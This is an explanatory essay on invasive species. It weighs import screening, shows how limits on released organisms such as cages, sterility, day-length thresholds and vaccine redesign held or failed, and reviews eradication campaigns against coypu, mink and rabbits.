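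Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits* (2007), compared the costs and benefits of the Australian system, which is nearly 90% accurate. They found a net economic benefit, even though screening excludes many harmless species for every invader and they used low estimates of the damage invaders do. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) cites an economic analysis in which the system began to pay for itself within a decade.

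This conclusion assumes that the system is as accurate with new imports as it was in tests on known plants. It also depends on the average cost of an invader, which is hard to estimate because a few species do most of the damage. The timing matters too, since a nursery loses sales at once but a weed may do little harm for decades. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing $10 million of damage is worth about $7.4 million today if the damage would occur in ten years, but only $2.3 million if it would occur in 50. If a harmless plant is worth $500,000, the ratio of 8.6 means that the refusals save more than they lose when the average weed would cost more than $4.3 million in today's terms. The damage in this example would exceed that threshold if it occurred in ten years, but not if it occurred in 50.

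Screening imported animals may also save money. A study of reptile and amphibian imports to the United States estimated that screening had a net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming mid-range damage, according to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*. In *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016) calculate expected harm by multiplying the chances of introduction, establishment, spread and impact by the size of the harm. They estimate that a species in the pet trade has a close to 100% chance of being introduced into the wild, because owners so often release pets or let them escape. They conclude that prevention generally brings the greatest long-term net benefit of any policy.

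Hulme, in *Weed risk assessment* (2012), reviewed the same kinds of evidence and was much less convinced. Hulme considered these systems usually too inaccurate for such rare events, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Experts have biases and disagree about what counts as harm, and the scores do not express uncertainty. Even an improved questionnaire might predict no better than two facts, whether the plant has invaded elsewhere and how well the climate suits it. Lonsdale cites some support for this, a study in which Caley and Kuhnert removed most of the 49 questions with little loss of accuracy.

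If two facts largely determine the result, the questionnaire could be shorter, and officials could still use it to refuse plants. Hulme's broader proposal is to spend more on finding and removing new invasions early, and to plan for several possible futures instead of trying to predict one. Plants suit this approach because they are easy to survey and often have long lag phases before they spread. It would also cover plants already in the country, which border screening misses. But people would have to search for decades for species they may not recognise, and act before a plant has done any obvious harm.

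Hulme disagrees with Keller and colleagues partly because nobody has good figures for the base rate or for the average cost of a weed. The case for refusing a plant on weak evidence is strong when one invader could cost far more than the plant is likely to be worth, as with another garden vine. The case is weaker for a crop or pasture plant that farmers badly need, where a careful look at the individual species is more useful than the score. Nurseries particularly want to avoid false alarms, and Conser, Seebacher and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*, designed a 19-question version for ornamental plants with this in mind. However, they selected the questions using only 21 invasive and 14 non-invasive plants.

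### Whether screening has reduced invasions

Lodge and colleagues list Australia's plant screening among efforts that have wholly or partly succeeded in keeping invaders out. The direct evidence is mostly about screening decisions. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) reviews what the system recommended for plants that people wanted to import or already held in Australian seed collections. Such a review can show which plants officials kept out, but not how many of them would have become weeds.

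Australia's general record of new weeds is also weak evidence of whether screening works. Before the system began, about 11 foreign plant species were establishing in the wild each year, according to Smith. Screening might explain a fall in that number after 1997, but it could be working even if the number did not fall, because gardens and pastures still contain thousands of plants from before 1997 that could escape at any time.

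A better study would compare plants accepted after 1997 with earlier imports of the same kind after the same number of years. Even this would take a long time to give a clear answer. Suppose officials accepted 1,000 plants, and a fifth of the eventual weeds became noticeable within 29 years. If 2% of imports become weeds without screening, there would be about four noticeable weeds by 2026, compared with about one if screening were 85% accurate. But even without screening, there would be a 9% chance of seeing one or none. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The case that screening prevents invasions therefore rests mainly on its accuracy in tests and on the fact that plants can't escape from gardens if they are never imported.

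### Species with no history

An approval list should have its greatest advantage with a species that has never left its native range, since a banned list would let it in. But assessors also have the least evidence about such a species. Questions about past invasions add no points for a plant that nobody has moved, and neither do questions left blank for lack of research. A little-known plant can therefore score close to zero, where the system begins to accept plants. The minimum of ten answered questions and the range of scores that leads to further evaluation give some protection.

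Assessors can partly fill the gap with information about similar species. The Weed Risk Assessment adds points if a plant's close relatives are weeds. Williams and colleagues, in *Weed risk assessment system for the N.Z. border*, call the effects of a new species speculative and estimate them from the damage done by existing weeds that grow in a similar form. They would judge a new vine, for example, by the damage other vines have done.

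An engineered plant has no history of its own either, but it has an unmodified parent. Keese and colleagues recommend scoring both plants with a related Australian questionnaire for plants already in the country. If the added gene changes an answer about spread or harm, assessors look more closely at the trait behind that answer. The comparison works best when the parent is well studied and the change is small.

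For animals, Bomford recommends caution where a species has little or no record of introductions, and warns that the absence of known risk factors does not indicate a low risk of harm. A species that has failed to establish in the past may also do so later. In 2004 Bomford and a colleague listed two aquarium fish, the pearl cichlid and the rosy barb, among the species that had failed to establish in Australia, but by 2008 both had established there.

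## Limits built into released organisms, and how evolution tested them

People sometimes accept a risky species because something limits it. They keep it in a cage, sterilise it, choose a species that can't survive the local climate, or engineer it so that its new genes die out. A species that would fail a screening questionnaire may then be acceptable for as long as the limit holds.

Natural selection can weaken a limit if some individuals are less bound by it, leave more offspring as a result, and pass the difference on. Evolution weakened some limits this way, one of them within two weeks. Other limits failed because of human actions, without any change in the organism.

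### Nets, cages and hives

In the 1860s, disease was killing silkworms and the American Civil War had disrupted the cotton supply, so a few amateur entomologists looked for other moths that could produce silk. One of them, Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, kept spongy moths (formerly called gypsy moths) behind his house in Medford, Massachusetts. Some escaped in 1868 or 1869.

Accounts of the escape differ. North Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Spongy Moth History* attributes it to a storm that overturned the enclosures, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Unwelcome Guests* says only that insects escaped from nets and cages. State of Connecticut's *A Brief History of the Spongy Moth* leaves open whether Trouvelot had asked for this species, since the eggs came in a mixed shipment from France. In any case, little more than netting kept this foreign forest insect out of North America's forests. Trouvelot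 tried to warn people but could not convince anyone that the escape mattered. The first outbreaks came about ten years later, in his neighbourhood.

The moth also had a natural limit, because the females can't fly. Northern Woodlands' *Gypsy Moth, Lymantria dispar* (2004) estimates that without human help it would have advanced about 1.25 miles (2 km) a year and would only have been nearing New York City by 2004, when it had in fact reached Wisconsin. The US Forest Service's *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America* puts the actual speed at 9.5 km a year from 1900 to 1915, 2.8 km from 1916 to 1965, and 20.9 km from 1966 to 1989. People carry the eggs on vehicles and outdoor goods, and an accidental introduction to Michigan gave the moth a second place to spread from, so the increase after 1965 did not require any improvement in the moth itself.

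African honeybees escaped from a professional breeding programme. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African queens to Brazil, where European bees made little honey in the tropical climate. According to *Social Insects in the Tropics*, he planned to cross the two kinds and keep the hybrids with the best traits. In 1957, before he could finish, 26 colonies with African queens left their hives near Rio Claro. EBSCO's *Killer Bees Invade the United States* attributes the escape to a careless beekeeper and says Kerr had 35 such colonies, so about three-quarters escaped.

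African genes might have reached the countryside even without the escape. eXtension's *Africanized Bees* reports that Kerr also bred African queens, inseminated them with sperm from European drones and distributed them to beekeepers in southern Brazil. The African bees' descendants spread north by 330 to 500 km a year, according to *Africanized Bees in North America*, and reached Texas in October 1990. They are much more defensive than European bees, a trait Kerr would have wanted to breed out.

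Modern laboratories confine insects far better. Hayes, Hosack and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and detecting potentially adverse ecological outcomes*, cite an estimate that a small insect's chance of escaping from one high-security facility is between one in 10 billion and one in 50 trillion. But those odds apply only if staff follow the procedures. A mistake like the one in Brazil is surely far more likely than one in 10 billion, so the risk of escape depends mostly on how often staff make them.

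### Sterile fish

Grass carp are fish from eastern Asia that eat water plants. Americans imported them in 1963 to clear weeds from ponds and canals, and some escaped and bred in the Mississippi basin. In the 1980s fish farmers began to sell sterile carp.

A normal grass carp has two sets of chromosomes. Just after fertilisation, the egg usually expels a spare set from the mother. If the farmer exposes the eggs to high pressure or sudden heat or cold at the right moment, they keep the spare set and grow into triploids, fish with three sets. Three sets can't divide evenly when the fish makes eggs or sperm, so nearly all of these have the wrong number of chromosomes, and any embryos die.

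The treatment doesn't work on every egg, so farmers test a drop of blood from every fish with a machine that measures the cell nuclei, which are larger in triploids. An inspector from the US Fish and Wildlife Service then tests 120 fish from each batch and rejects the batch if even one is fertile. The inspector would miss the fertile fish about 30% of the time if they made up 1% of the batch (0.99^120), and 89% of the time if they made up 0.1%. The inspection can catch a careless farmer, but safety depends mostly on the farmer's own tests.

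In 2012 a commercial fisherman caught four young grass carp in the Sandusky River, an Ohio tributary of Lake Erie. All four had the normal two sets of chromosomes, and the chemistry of their ear bones indicated that they had hatched in the river. Researchers found fertilised eggs there in 2015, and later in the nearby Maumee River.

Ohio allowed only triploids, but some other states allowed fertile grass carp. Nobody knows where the parents came from. They could have escaped from a state where they were legal, or someone could have stocked them illegally or missed them in a batch of triploids. None of these explanations requires a sterile fish to have become fertile again. The sterility seems to have worked, but it could not protect Lake Erie from fertile fish. Florida had a similar problem with the cactus moth, which reached the state after an island government had released it.

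Sterility has worked well against some insects. In the sterile insect technique, people rear a pest in huge numbers, sterilise it with radiation and release it to mate with wild insects, which then produce no young. Teem, Alphey and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species*, credit this method with eradicating the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, from the south-eastern United States. They warn that radiation does not fully sterilise some species and can make males worse at competing for mates.

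### A pear tree that could not fertilise itself

American nurseries began selling the Bradford pear, a variety of the Chinese species Callery pear, in the early 1960s. It had white flowers and a neat shape that suited suburban streets. It also produced hardly any fruit, so it made little mess and seemed unable to spread.

Bradford pears have a recognition system that prevents inbreeding by stopping pollen from growing in a flower that carries the same version of a particular gene. Nurseries propagate the trees by grafting cuttings, so all Bradfords are genetically identical and reject one another's pollen.

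The Bradford's branches tended to split, so nurseries brought out sturdier varieties such as Aristocrat and Chanticleer. None of these could fertilise itself either, but they carried different versions of the gene and could fertilise the Bradfords. The rootstocks sometimes sprouted and flowered, and they supplied pollen too, because they had grown from seed and differed genetically from the trees grafted onto them. Birds ate the fruit and spread the seeds, and thorny thickets of wild pears now grow in fields and along roads across much of the eastern United States. Ohio banned sales in 2023, about 60 years after the Bradford went on the market.

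Testing each variety by itself would not have revealed the problem. If all the varieties can fertilise one another, two varieties make one fertile pair and ten make 45. A nursery that tested the tenth variety would find it as sterile with its own pollen as the other nine, but planting it near them would create nine new fertile pairs. The pears did not need to evolve to escape this limit, because the nurseries' assumption of sterility held only on streets planted with one variety, and the nurseries went on to sell several.

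### The beetle that was supposed to stay north

Tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and North Africa, covers at least 360,000 hectares along rivers in western North America. It crowds out native plants and makes fires worse. In 1986 the US Department of Agriculture began looking for insects that would eat it, and chose a leaf beetle from central Asia, *Diorhabda carinulata*.

In 1995, a few months before the first planned release, the government listed the southwestern willow flycatcher as endangered. This small bird had lost much of its native habitat and often nested in tamarisk, so a beetle that ate only its intended target could still destroy the bird's nesting sites. The account that follows comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's decision in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Vilsack* (2017). The department agreed to keep its beetle cages at least 200 miles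 from tamarisk where flycatchers nested, and removed Arizona and southern Nevada from the programme. It released beetles from the cages in 2001.

The beetles did well in the north but failed in the south because of day length. Many insects survive winter by entering diapause, a dormant state in which they stop breeding. This beetle enters diapause when days become shorter than a threshold. Bean, Dudley and Keller (2007), in *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata*, measured it at between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes, depending on temperature. That suited northern China, where summer days are long and winter comes early. Further south, summer days are shorter, so the beetles stopped breeding while the weather was still hot and the tamarisk green. They then had to live on their reserves for much longer, and Bean and colleagues predicted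 that more would die south of the 38th parallel.

For a larger programme in 13 states, which began in 2005, officials assumed that the beetles could not survive south of 37° N and that flycatchers nested only south of about that line, which seemed to keep the two apart. They also assumed that the beetles would spread slowly. The Fish and Wildlife Service worried that the beetles might spread faster and asked for a contingency plan, but it accepted the proposal.

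The threshold was a poor barrier because it varied among beetles and they could inherit it. Selection in the south could then work as follows:

1. A beetle with a high threshold stops breeding in early summer, and many like it starve before spring.
2. A beetle with a slightly lower threshold breeds for a few more days, leaves more young and has a shorter wait until spring.
3. Its young inherit the lower threshold, so the average falls in the next generation.
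4. The population can now survive a little further south, where the days are shorter still, and the process repeats.

Even a rare trait can take over quickly in this way. Suppose that 1% of the beetles have a lower threshold, and that each year they leave three times as many surviving descendants per beetle as the rest. After seven years, beetles with the lower threshold would make up about 96% of the population. The real trait probably depends on many genes, so it would change gradually.

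For *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion* (2012), Bean, Dalin and Dudley sampled beetles at four sites seven years after the release. The day length that triggers diapause had fallen, and it varied with latitude. At one site, the change was associated with 16 extra days of breeding. For *Tamarisk biocontrol* (2014), Bean, Dudley and Dalin compared beetles from Delta, Utah, with beetles from farther south, at 36.5° N. In hot conditions, the threshold was 14.6 hours for the northern beetles and 14.28 hours for the southern ones. Late July days at that latitude shorten by less than two minutes a day, so the difference of about 19 minutes would add roughly two weeks of breeding. The 2014 study gives the original threshold as 14.6 hours, which is lower than the 2007 range, so the comparison between the two sites is more reliable than one between studies.

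The limit moved but did not disappear. In 2014 the southern beetles still went dormant up to three months before the tamarisk lost its leaves, and Bean and colleagues gave this as one reason the advance had slowed near the 36th parallel, about 220 km south of the original limit.

Beetles first reached the flycatcher because people had moved them, and evolution was a later cause. State and local officials in Utah collected beetles at Delta and released them near Saint George, almost on the 37th parallel, to kill the tamarisk there. The department found out about the release in 2008. The beetles spread from Saint George into Arizona, and the court found no sign that any other release had contributed.

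The first species had failed further south, so researchers had also brought in three close relatives from places such as Crete, Tunisia and Uzbekistan and released them there, mainly in western Texas (Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues, 2021, *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)*). In 2009 the department heard that beetles were breeding as far south as 32° N. These almost certainly belonged to the southern species, since the first, northern species had not spread nearly that far. The three southern species now interbreed in the wild, and sites with hybrids have more genetic variation for selection to act on.

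In June 2010 the department ended the programme. *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar* (Dowdy, 2010) cancelled every permit to move or release the beetles and threatened fines of up to $250,000 for anyone who moved them without a permit. Officials considered eradicating the beetles impractical because it would be expensive, would probably fail and might harm other species. In 2017 the court ruled that the department had breached its duty to conserve the flycatcher, because ending the programme did nothing to repair the habitat.

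Sources disagree about how much the beetle will harm the bird. One of the plaintiffs told the Los Angeles Times that the beetle would wipe out the middle of the bird's range (*Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher*). *Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (2022), a review that favours biological control, calls the programme beneficial and the beetles permanent. Both could prove partly right if native willows replace the dying tamarisk quickly enough, since the bird nested in willows before it nested in tamarisk.

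### Faster toads

The day-length threshold evolved because it affected how many young a beetle left. But a population can evolve to spread faster even when faster animals leave no more young than slower ones. Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022) explain this process, called spatial sorting, in *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*. The animals that travel furthest form the front of an invasion. They mate with one another because no slower animals have arrived yet, and their young inherit the tendency to travel far. The fastest of those young form the next front.

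The cane toad, released in Queensland in 1935, is the best-known case. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that the toads' invasion front had advanced about 10 km a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, and by then was advancing more than 50 km a year. The first toads to reach a site had longer legs for their size than later arrivals, and longer-legged toads moved further over a few days.

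Those observations don't prove that the toads evolved. A species can spread faster without evolving, as the spongy moth did because of vehicles, and the toads had moved from the hilly east coast into hot, flat country that might be easier to cross. To test whether the toads had evolved, Phillips, Brown and Shine bred toads from the front and from long-settled areas, raised the young in the same conditions and tracked them. In their 2010 paper, they report that the young of front-line parents travelled faster. Because both groups had grown up in the same conditions, the difference was probably inherited.

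Anyone who used the toads' speed in the 1950s to predict when they would reach a distant reserve would have allowed about five times too long. The early figures were accurate, but later generations of toads moved faster.

Tamarisk beetles show a weaker form of the same effect. Clark and colleagues collected beetles from four original release sites and four sites at the southern edge of their range. They raised the beetles in the laboratory, then attached males to small devices that measure flight. Edge males flew more only in some conditions, particularly if they had not mated and had grown up alone. Edge females were larger and tended to breed sooner. Clark and colleagues conclude that natural selection at the edge probably mattered more than spatial sorting.

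### Diets that did not change

Day-length responses and legs can evolve within decades, but Stahlke and colleagues write that nobody has documented a change in an agent's fundamental host range, meaning the set of plants on which it can complete its development. The thistle weevil fits this pattern, since its preferences had not changed when researchers retested it. If host range did evolve, an insect released against a weed might start eating a crop, and host-specificity testing would then give only temporary protection.

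One likely reason is that a new diet requires several changes together. The insect has to find the plant, accept it for egg-laying and survive its chemical defences, and a female with only the first two traits will lay eggs that die. By contrast, a beetle benefits slightly and immediately if its day-length threshold falls by even one minute. Insects are also under less pressure to change diet while the target weed is abundant, though that may not last where an agent succeeds in making the weed scarce.

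The evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because researchers have rarely repeated the original tests decades after a release and could miss a small change. Crosses between released populations might also produce unexpected combinations of traits, so Stahlke and colleagues recommend monitoring wherever people have released several related agents.

### A vaccine redesigned against evolution

The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened virus. Vaccinated children shed it in their stools, and it can spread to other people, which helps immunise them. In rare cases the virus regains its strength and paralyses someone, and where few people are immune it can start an outbreak.

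In the older type 2 strain, called the Sabin strain, the weakness depends mainly on one letter of the genome, at position 481. This letter is in a folded stretch of RNA that the virus needs to make its proteins. Changing it back makes the fold more stable and lets the virus multiply better in the gut, so selection strongly favours the change and the limit fails quickly. *The safety and immunogenicity of two novel live attenuated monovalent (serotype 2)*, which reports a clinical trial of two redesigned strains, cites earlier studies of the Sabin strain. In one, 33–96% of the virus in each sample had reverted at this position seven days after vaccination. In another, almost all of it had reverted within 14 days.

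Health agencies stopped routinely using the type 2 Sabin vaccine strain after the World Health Organization declared wild type 2 polio eradicated in 2015. Outbreaks of poliovirus descended from the vaccine then increased, because fewer people were immune. The agencies fought them with the same strain, which started new outbreaks, according to *Quantitative RT-PCR Assays for Quantification of Undesirable Mutants*.

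The replacement, nOPV2, has several changes designed to keep it weak. Its designers rebuilt the folded stretch of RNA so that strengthening any of its bonds takes two matching mutations, one on each side of the fold. A single mutation leaves the bond no stronger, so selection does not favour it. Other changes make the virus copy itself more accurately and swap genetic material less often.

Requiring two changes instead of one makes a large difference. If a particular copying error occurs in one of every 100,000 new viruses, about 10,000 in a billion would have that error, but there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that any had a given pair of such errors.

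Trials support the design. *Assessment of genetic changes and neurovirulence* found that the Sabin strain quickly reverted in the key stretch of its genome and became more dangerous, while the redesigned viruses showed no reversion in that stretch. In mice bred to be susceptible to polio, a reverted Sabin sample paralysed 90% of the animals. Samples of the new strains paralysed 1.6–6.9%, even though they had lost a second, less important source of weakness that the designers had left unprotected.

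These results came from small numbers of samples. *Genetic and phenotypic stability of poliovirus shed from infants*, for example, tested 72 samples in mice. A rare way around the limit might appear only after millions of vaccinations. *Rapid emergence and transmission of virulence-associated mutations in the oral poliovirus vaccine* reports that health workers had given more than 600 million doses since 2021. In 2023 health agencies announced the first outbreaks descended from nOPV2, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burundi. The redesign had blocked the easiest route back to virulence, but the virus could still exchange genetic material with related gut viruses, and this had replaced some of the protected parts.

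### Genes that die out and genes that spread

Engineers can also build a limit into an animal's genes. One method releases male insects carrying a gene that kills the offspring they have with wild females before those offspring can pass it on. Teem and colleagues point out that this requires releasing enormous numbers of insects repeatedly. The releases are expensive, but they also make the method controllable, because the effect fades if people stop them.

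Idaho's fisheries agency uses a similar method against brook trout without genetic engineering. Normal males have one X and one Y chromosome. The agency treats young fish with hormones and breeds from them to produce males with two Y chromosomes, which can father only sons. In a trial in four streams, these males made up about 3.1% of the adult trout at spawning time and fathered 3.7% of the young, all of them male. If the agency keeps stocking them, the population should eventually run out of females and collapse. If it stops early, the sex ratio should return to normal.

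Unlike a built-in limit, a self-sustaining gene drive helps a gene spread. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to half of its young. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) describes how a drive can raise that share. An animal inherits the drive on one chromosome and the ordinary version of the gene on the matching one. The drive produces an enzyme, Cas9, that cuts the ordinary version, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes one to nearly all of its young.

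If copying succeeds in a share *c* of cases and the drive does not harm its carriers, its frequency *q* grows to *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*) in the next generation. With *c* at 90%, a drive that starts at 1% exceeds 99% after ten generations. Over the same ten generations, a self-limiting gene whose frequency halves each generation would fall from 1% to 0.001%. Real drives would probably spread more slowly because they may harm the animals that carry them. *Spatiotemporal Controllability and Environmental Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Gene Drive Organisms* (Then, Kawall and Valenzuela, 2020) predicts that most will need dozens of generations.

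Evolution could stop a drive as well as spread it. If the cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, the site may change so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. When a drive reduces fertility, animals with a resistant site have more offspring, and the drive can become less common. Esvelt and colleagues suggest cutting several sites at once, so that resistance would need several mutations, much as nOPV2 needs two. That would make the drive more effective but also harder to stop. They expect that drives will almost inevitably cross national borders, and propose further drives that could overwrite a harmful one. Hayes and colleagues note that nobody has tried such reversals in the field. They also warn that isolation can fail, as it did when a rabbit virus escaped from an Australian island during a trial.

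Then and colleagues, who work for institutes critical of genetic engineering, would refuse any release that regulators probably could not confine in space and time. They argue that a risk assessment can't be conclusive if later generations may behave differently in places nobody has studied. The proposal is consistent, but it would rule out most self-sustaining gene drives because they are designed to spread. Applied to ordinary organisms, it would also have ruled out the vedalia beetle, which saved California's citrus groves. Supporters of gene drives against malaria mosquitoes can reply that refusing a release also does harm, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

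Nobody appears to have released an engineered self-sustaining gene drive in the wild by late 2026, so the evidence on such drives comes from laboratories and models. Companies have, however, released self-limiting insects on a large scale, including in Brazil.

### Which limits held

| Limit | Organism | Outcome | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and cages | Spongy moth | Failed | Weak enclosure or careless handling |
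| Hives | African honeybee | Failed | Human error, and probably deliberate distribution |
| Three sets of chromosomes | Grass carp | Held in the treated fish, but fertile fish bred | Fertile fish remained available |
| Inability to self-fertilise | Callery pear | Failed | Untested assumption about mixing varieties |
| Day-length response | Tamarisk beetle | Moved about 220 km south | People carried beetles south, and then the beetles evolved |
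| Narrow diet | Tested weed agents | No documented change in the plants they can live on | None |
| Mainly one weakening mutation | Sabin type 2 vaccine | Failed within days or weeks | Evolution |
| Several linked mutations | nOPV2 vaccine | Held in trials, with some later outbreaks | Evolution, by a harder route |
| Sterility from radiation | Screwworm | Held well enough to eradicate the fly locally | None |
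| Self-sustaining drive | None released | Untested in the wild | Not applicable |

Human decisions caused or started more of these failures than evolution did. The table can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because cages and sterile fish that work attract little attention. Evolution was most effective at overcoming these limits where one small inherited change brought an immediate advantage, as with the beetle's threshold and the Sabin strain. It was less effective where an organism needed several changes at once. Designers can sometimes make escape depend on several changes, as they did with nOPV2, but a better design would not have stopped officials in Utah from collecting beetles and moving them south.

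## Attempts to regain control after an escape

An escape matters less if people can reverse it. If 20% of introduced species escaped and people removed three-quarters of those, 5% would remain at large. American officials thought eradicating the tamarisk beetle was impractical, but people have removed many other introduced species, mostly from small islands.

### How often removal succeeds

The 2023 IPBES assessment reports 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced species on 998 islands, with an 88% success rate. Those figures come from Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, and cover only vertebrates. The 88% represents 1,081 successes in 1,227 attempts, excluding attempts with no final result and another 167 in which the species later came back. Counting those 167 as failures lowers the rate to 78%. The true rate is probably lower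 still, because failures often go unreported.

More than half of the attempts were against rats, which mostly reached islands as stowaways. Success rates are similar for animals that people usually introduced on purpose, at 91% for rabbits and hares and 92% for goats and other hoofed animals. But the islands were small. Half of the successful rabbit removals covered 90 hectares or less. The only successful removal of a frog or toad covered about seven hectares, a tiny fraction of the area that cane toads now occupy in Australia.

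Three other counts cover larger areas or different organisms. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016) reviews campaigns in Britain, Ireland and Belgium. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) collects campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases worldwide. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell) tracks every weed eradication that the country's conservation department began between 1998 and 2004.

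| Target | Source | Campaigns | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates on islands | Spatz and colleagues | 1,227 | 88% |
| Mammals over larger areas | Robertson and colleagues | 15 | 80% |
| Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | Pluess and colleagues | 173 | 51% |
| The same, infested area below 49 km² | Pluess and colleagues | Not given | 67% |
| The same, infested area above 49 km² | Pluess and colleagues | Not given | 33% |
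| Weeds in New Zealand | Howell | 111 | 4% |

The 80% for mammals includes three campaigns that cleared an area but left animals next to it, so trapping has to continue along the edge. The other successes, nine of the 15 campaigns (60%), were true eradications. Robertson and colleagues found no sign that larger campaigns failed more often, but 15 cases are too few to rule it out. Doubling the area cut the cost per square kilometre by about 10%, so the total cost rose by about 80%.

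Success rates clearly differed by area in the worldwide data. The 49 km² boundary best separated the successes from the failures in those campaigns, so it is only a rough guide elsewhere. Pluess and colleagues also counted campaigns still running in 2009 as failures.

New Zealand's 4% success rate could also rise, because 86 of the programmes were still under way in 2008. But nearly half of those 86 had not cleared a single site, and the four successes each covered less than a hectare. Weeds can survive as buried seed, and staff often underestimated how far the weeds had spread. One programme against butterfly bush was abandoned after staff found 131 new sites in four years. According to IPBES, nobody appears to have fully eradicated an established invasive species in the sea.

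### The coypu in Britain

The coypu is a large South American rodent that British farmers began importing for its fur around 1929. Some escaped into the marshes of East Anglia, where they ate crops and burrowed into river banks.

A campaign against the coypu in the 1960s failed. WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals*, a first-hand account, describes how trappers started at the edge of the animal's range and worked inwards in rings towards the Broads, the wetlands where coypu were most common. While the trappers caught the few coypu at the edge, those in the Broads bred quickly and moved back into the cleared land.

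Numbers rose again after several mild winters, and in 1977 the government set up a group to plan a new strategy. Researchers gave the group computer simulations of the population and showed that cage traps alone could clear a 30-kilometre stretch of river, according to RINSE (2013), a European project on introduced species. The second campaign began in 1981 with a manager, three foremen and 24 trappers. The agriculture ministry paid half the cost, and the regional water authority and local drainage boards paid the rest.

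The trappers covered about 19,000 square kilometres and removed 34,822 coypus. In January 1989, two years before the funding was due to end, the agriculture minister announced success but added that nobody could be certain the animal was extinct in the wild (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 January 1989 vol 144 c676W*, 1989). *A success story*, a short history, reports no confirmed sightings since and puts the total cost at £2.5 million.

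The organisers also dealt with the trappers' incentive to leave some coypu alive. A trapper who catches the last coypu loses his job, and one who is paid a bounty for each animal earns more if some survive to breed. Robertson and colleagues found that British bounty schemes never achieved an eradication. According to Shooting UK's *What happened to the coypu in England?*, the coypu campaign was to end after ten years whatever the result, and the trappers would get a large bonus if they finished early.

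Britain's campaign against American mink from 1964 to 1969 failed. It had fewer advantages than the second coypu campaign. Mink farms were still open and could supply new escapees, whereas coypu farming had ended decades before the second coypu campaign began. The mink campaign also had only 77 trapper-years for 184,000 square kilometres, about one twenty-fourth of the effort per square kilometre that went into removing the coypu. Smaller areas have since proved manageable. Martin and Baker, in *Landscape-scale eradication of American mink*, report that supervised volunteers effectively cleared 5,853 square kilometres of eastern England within three years.

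### Viruses against rabbits

Trapping could not rid Australia of the rabbits descended from Thomas Austin's release, so scientists there tried disease. IPBES says that biological control has been very effective against only a few invasive vertebrates, and the rabbit is the best-known example.

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it causes little more than a skin swelling in the local wild rabbits. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, and the first strain used in Australia killed more than 99% of those it infected. Scientists released it in the Murray valley in 1950. It seemed to die out, but that December mosquitoes began carrying it along the rivers of the south-east. By a common estimate, Australia's rabbit population fell from 600 million to 100 million within two years.

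The virus and the rabbits then both evolved. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested virus samples on laboratory rabbits and found that, within a few years, the most common strains were ones that killed 70–95% of them. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits, so a strain that kills in ten days has less time to spread than one that kills in three weeks. The mildest strains also spread less well, because the sores they caused contained less virus.

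The rabbits that survived each outbreak tended to be more resistant, and they passed this resistance on. Researchers at Lake Urana in New South Wales caught young rabbits that had never been exposed to the virus and infected them with one standard strain. It killed about 90% of them at first, but only about 25% after the population had been through seven outbreaks. Some later strains of the virus, however, were again highly lethal to laboratory rabbits.

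Myxomatosis also spread to places where most people had not chosen to have it. In 1952 a French doctor infected rabbits on his own estate with the virus to get rid of them. The disease spread across France, killing most of the wild rabbits, and reached Britain the following year.

In 1991 Australia imported a second virus, rabbit calicivirus, which usually kills an adult rabbit within about three days. Scientists tested it in a secure laboratory and began a trial in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, in March 1995. By October, before the government had decided whether to release it, the virus had reached the mainland, probably carried by flies. Efforts to contain the outbreak failed, and the government approved the virus in 1996. In 1997 New Zealand refused to import it, but within two months farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it.

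The virus's escape was a clear loss of control, even though the virus did what its importers had hoped. Rabbit numbers fell by as much as 95% in some dry parts of Australia. They fell less in cooler, wetter areas, where a related but harmless virus had given many rabbits partial immunity. Testing seems to have been right about which animals the virus would infect, because it has not become a known threat to Australia's native mammals.

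Australia's rabbits began to recover in the 2000s as they evolved some resistance to calicivirus. The virus has stayed lethal, probably because flies can pick it up from carcasses, so a strain can keep spreading after it kills its host. In 2015 a new type of calicivirus arrived by an unknown route and cut rabbit numbers by about 60% on average. The government released another strain in 2017, with a smaller effect. Viruses have saved farmers enormous sums but have not eradicated the rabbits in more than 70 years of use.

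### What delay costs

People often discover an invader only after it has become common. *Should Biological Invasions Be Managed as Natural Disasters?* (Ricciardi, Palmer and Yan, 2011) gives the example of the spiny water flea, a small Eurasian crustacean, in Harp Lake, Ontario. When researchers first detected it, there was one per cubic metre, or about nine million in the lake. Reaching that number from a single animal takes about 23 doublings. A survey a thousand times as sensitive would have detected the water flea only ten doublings earlier, when there were already about 9,000.

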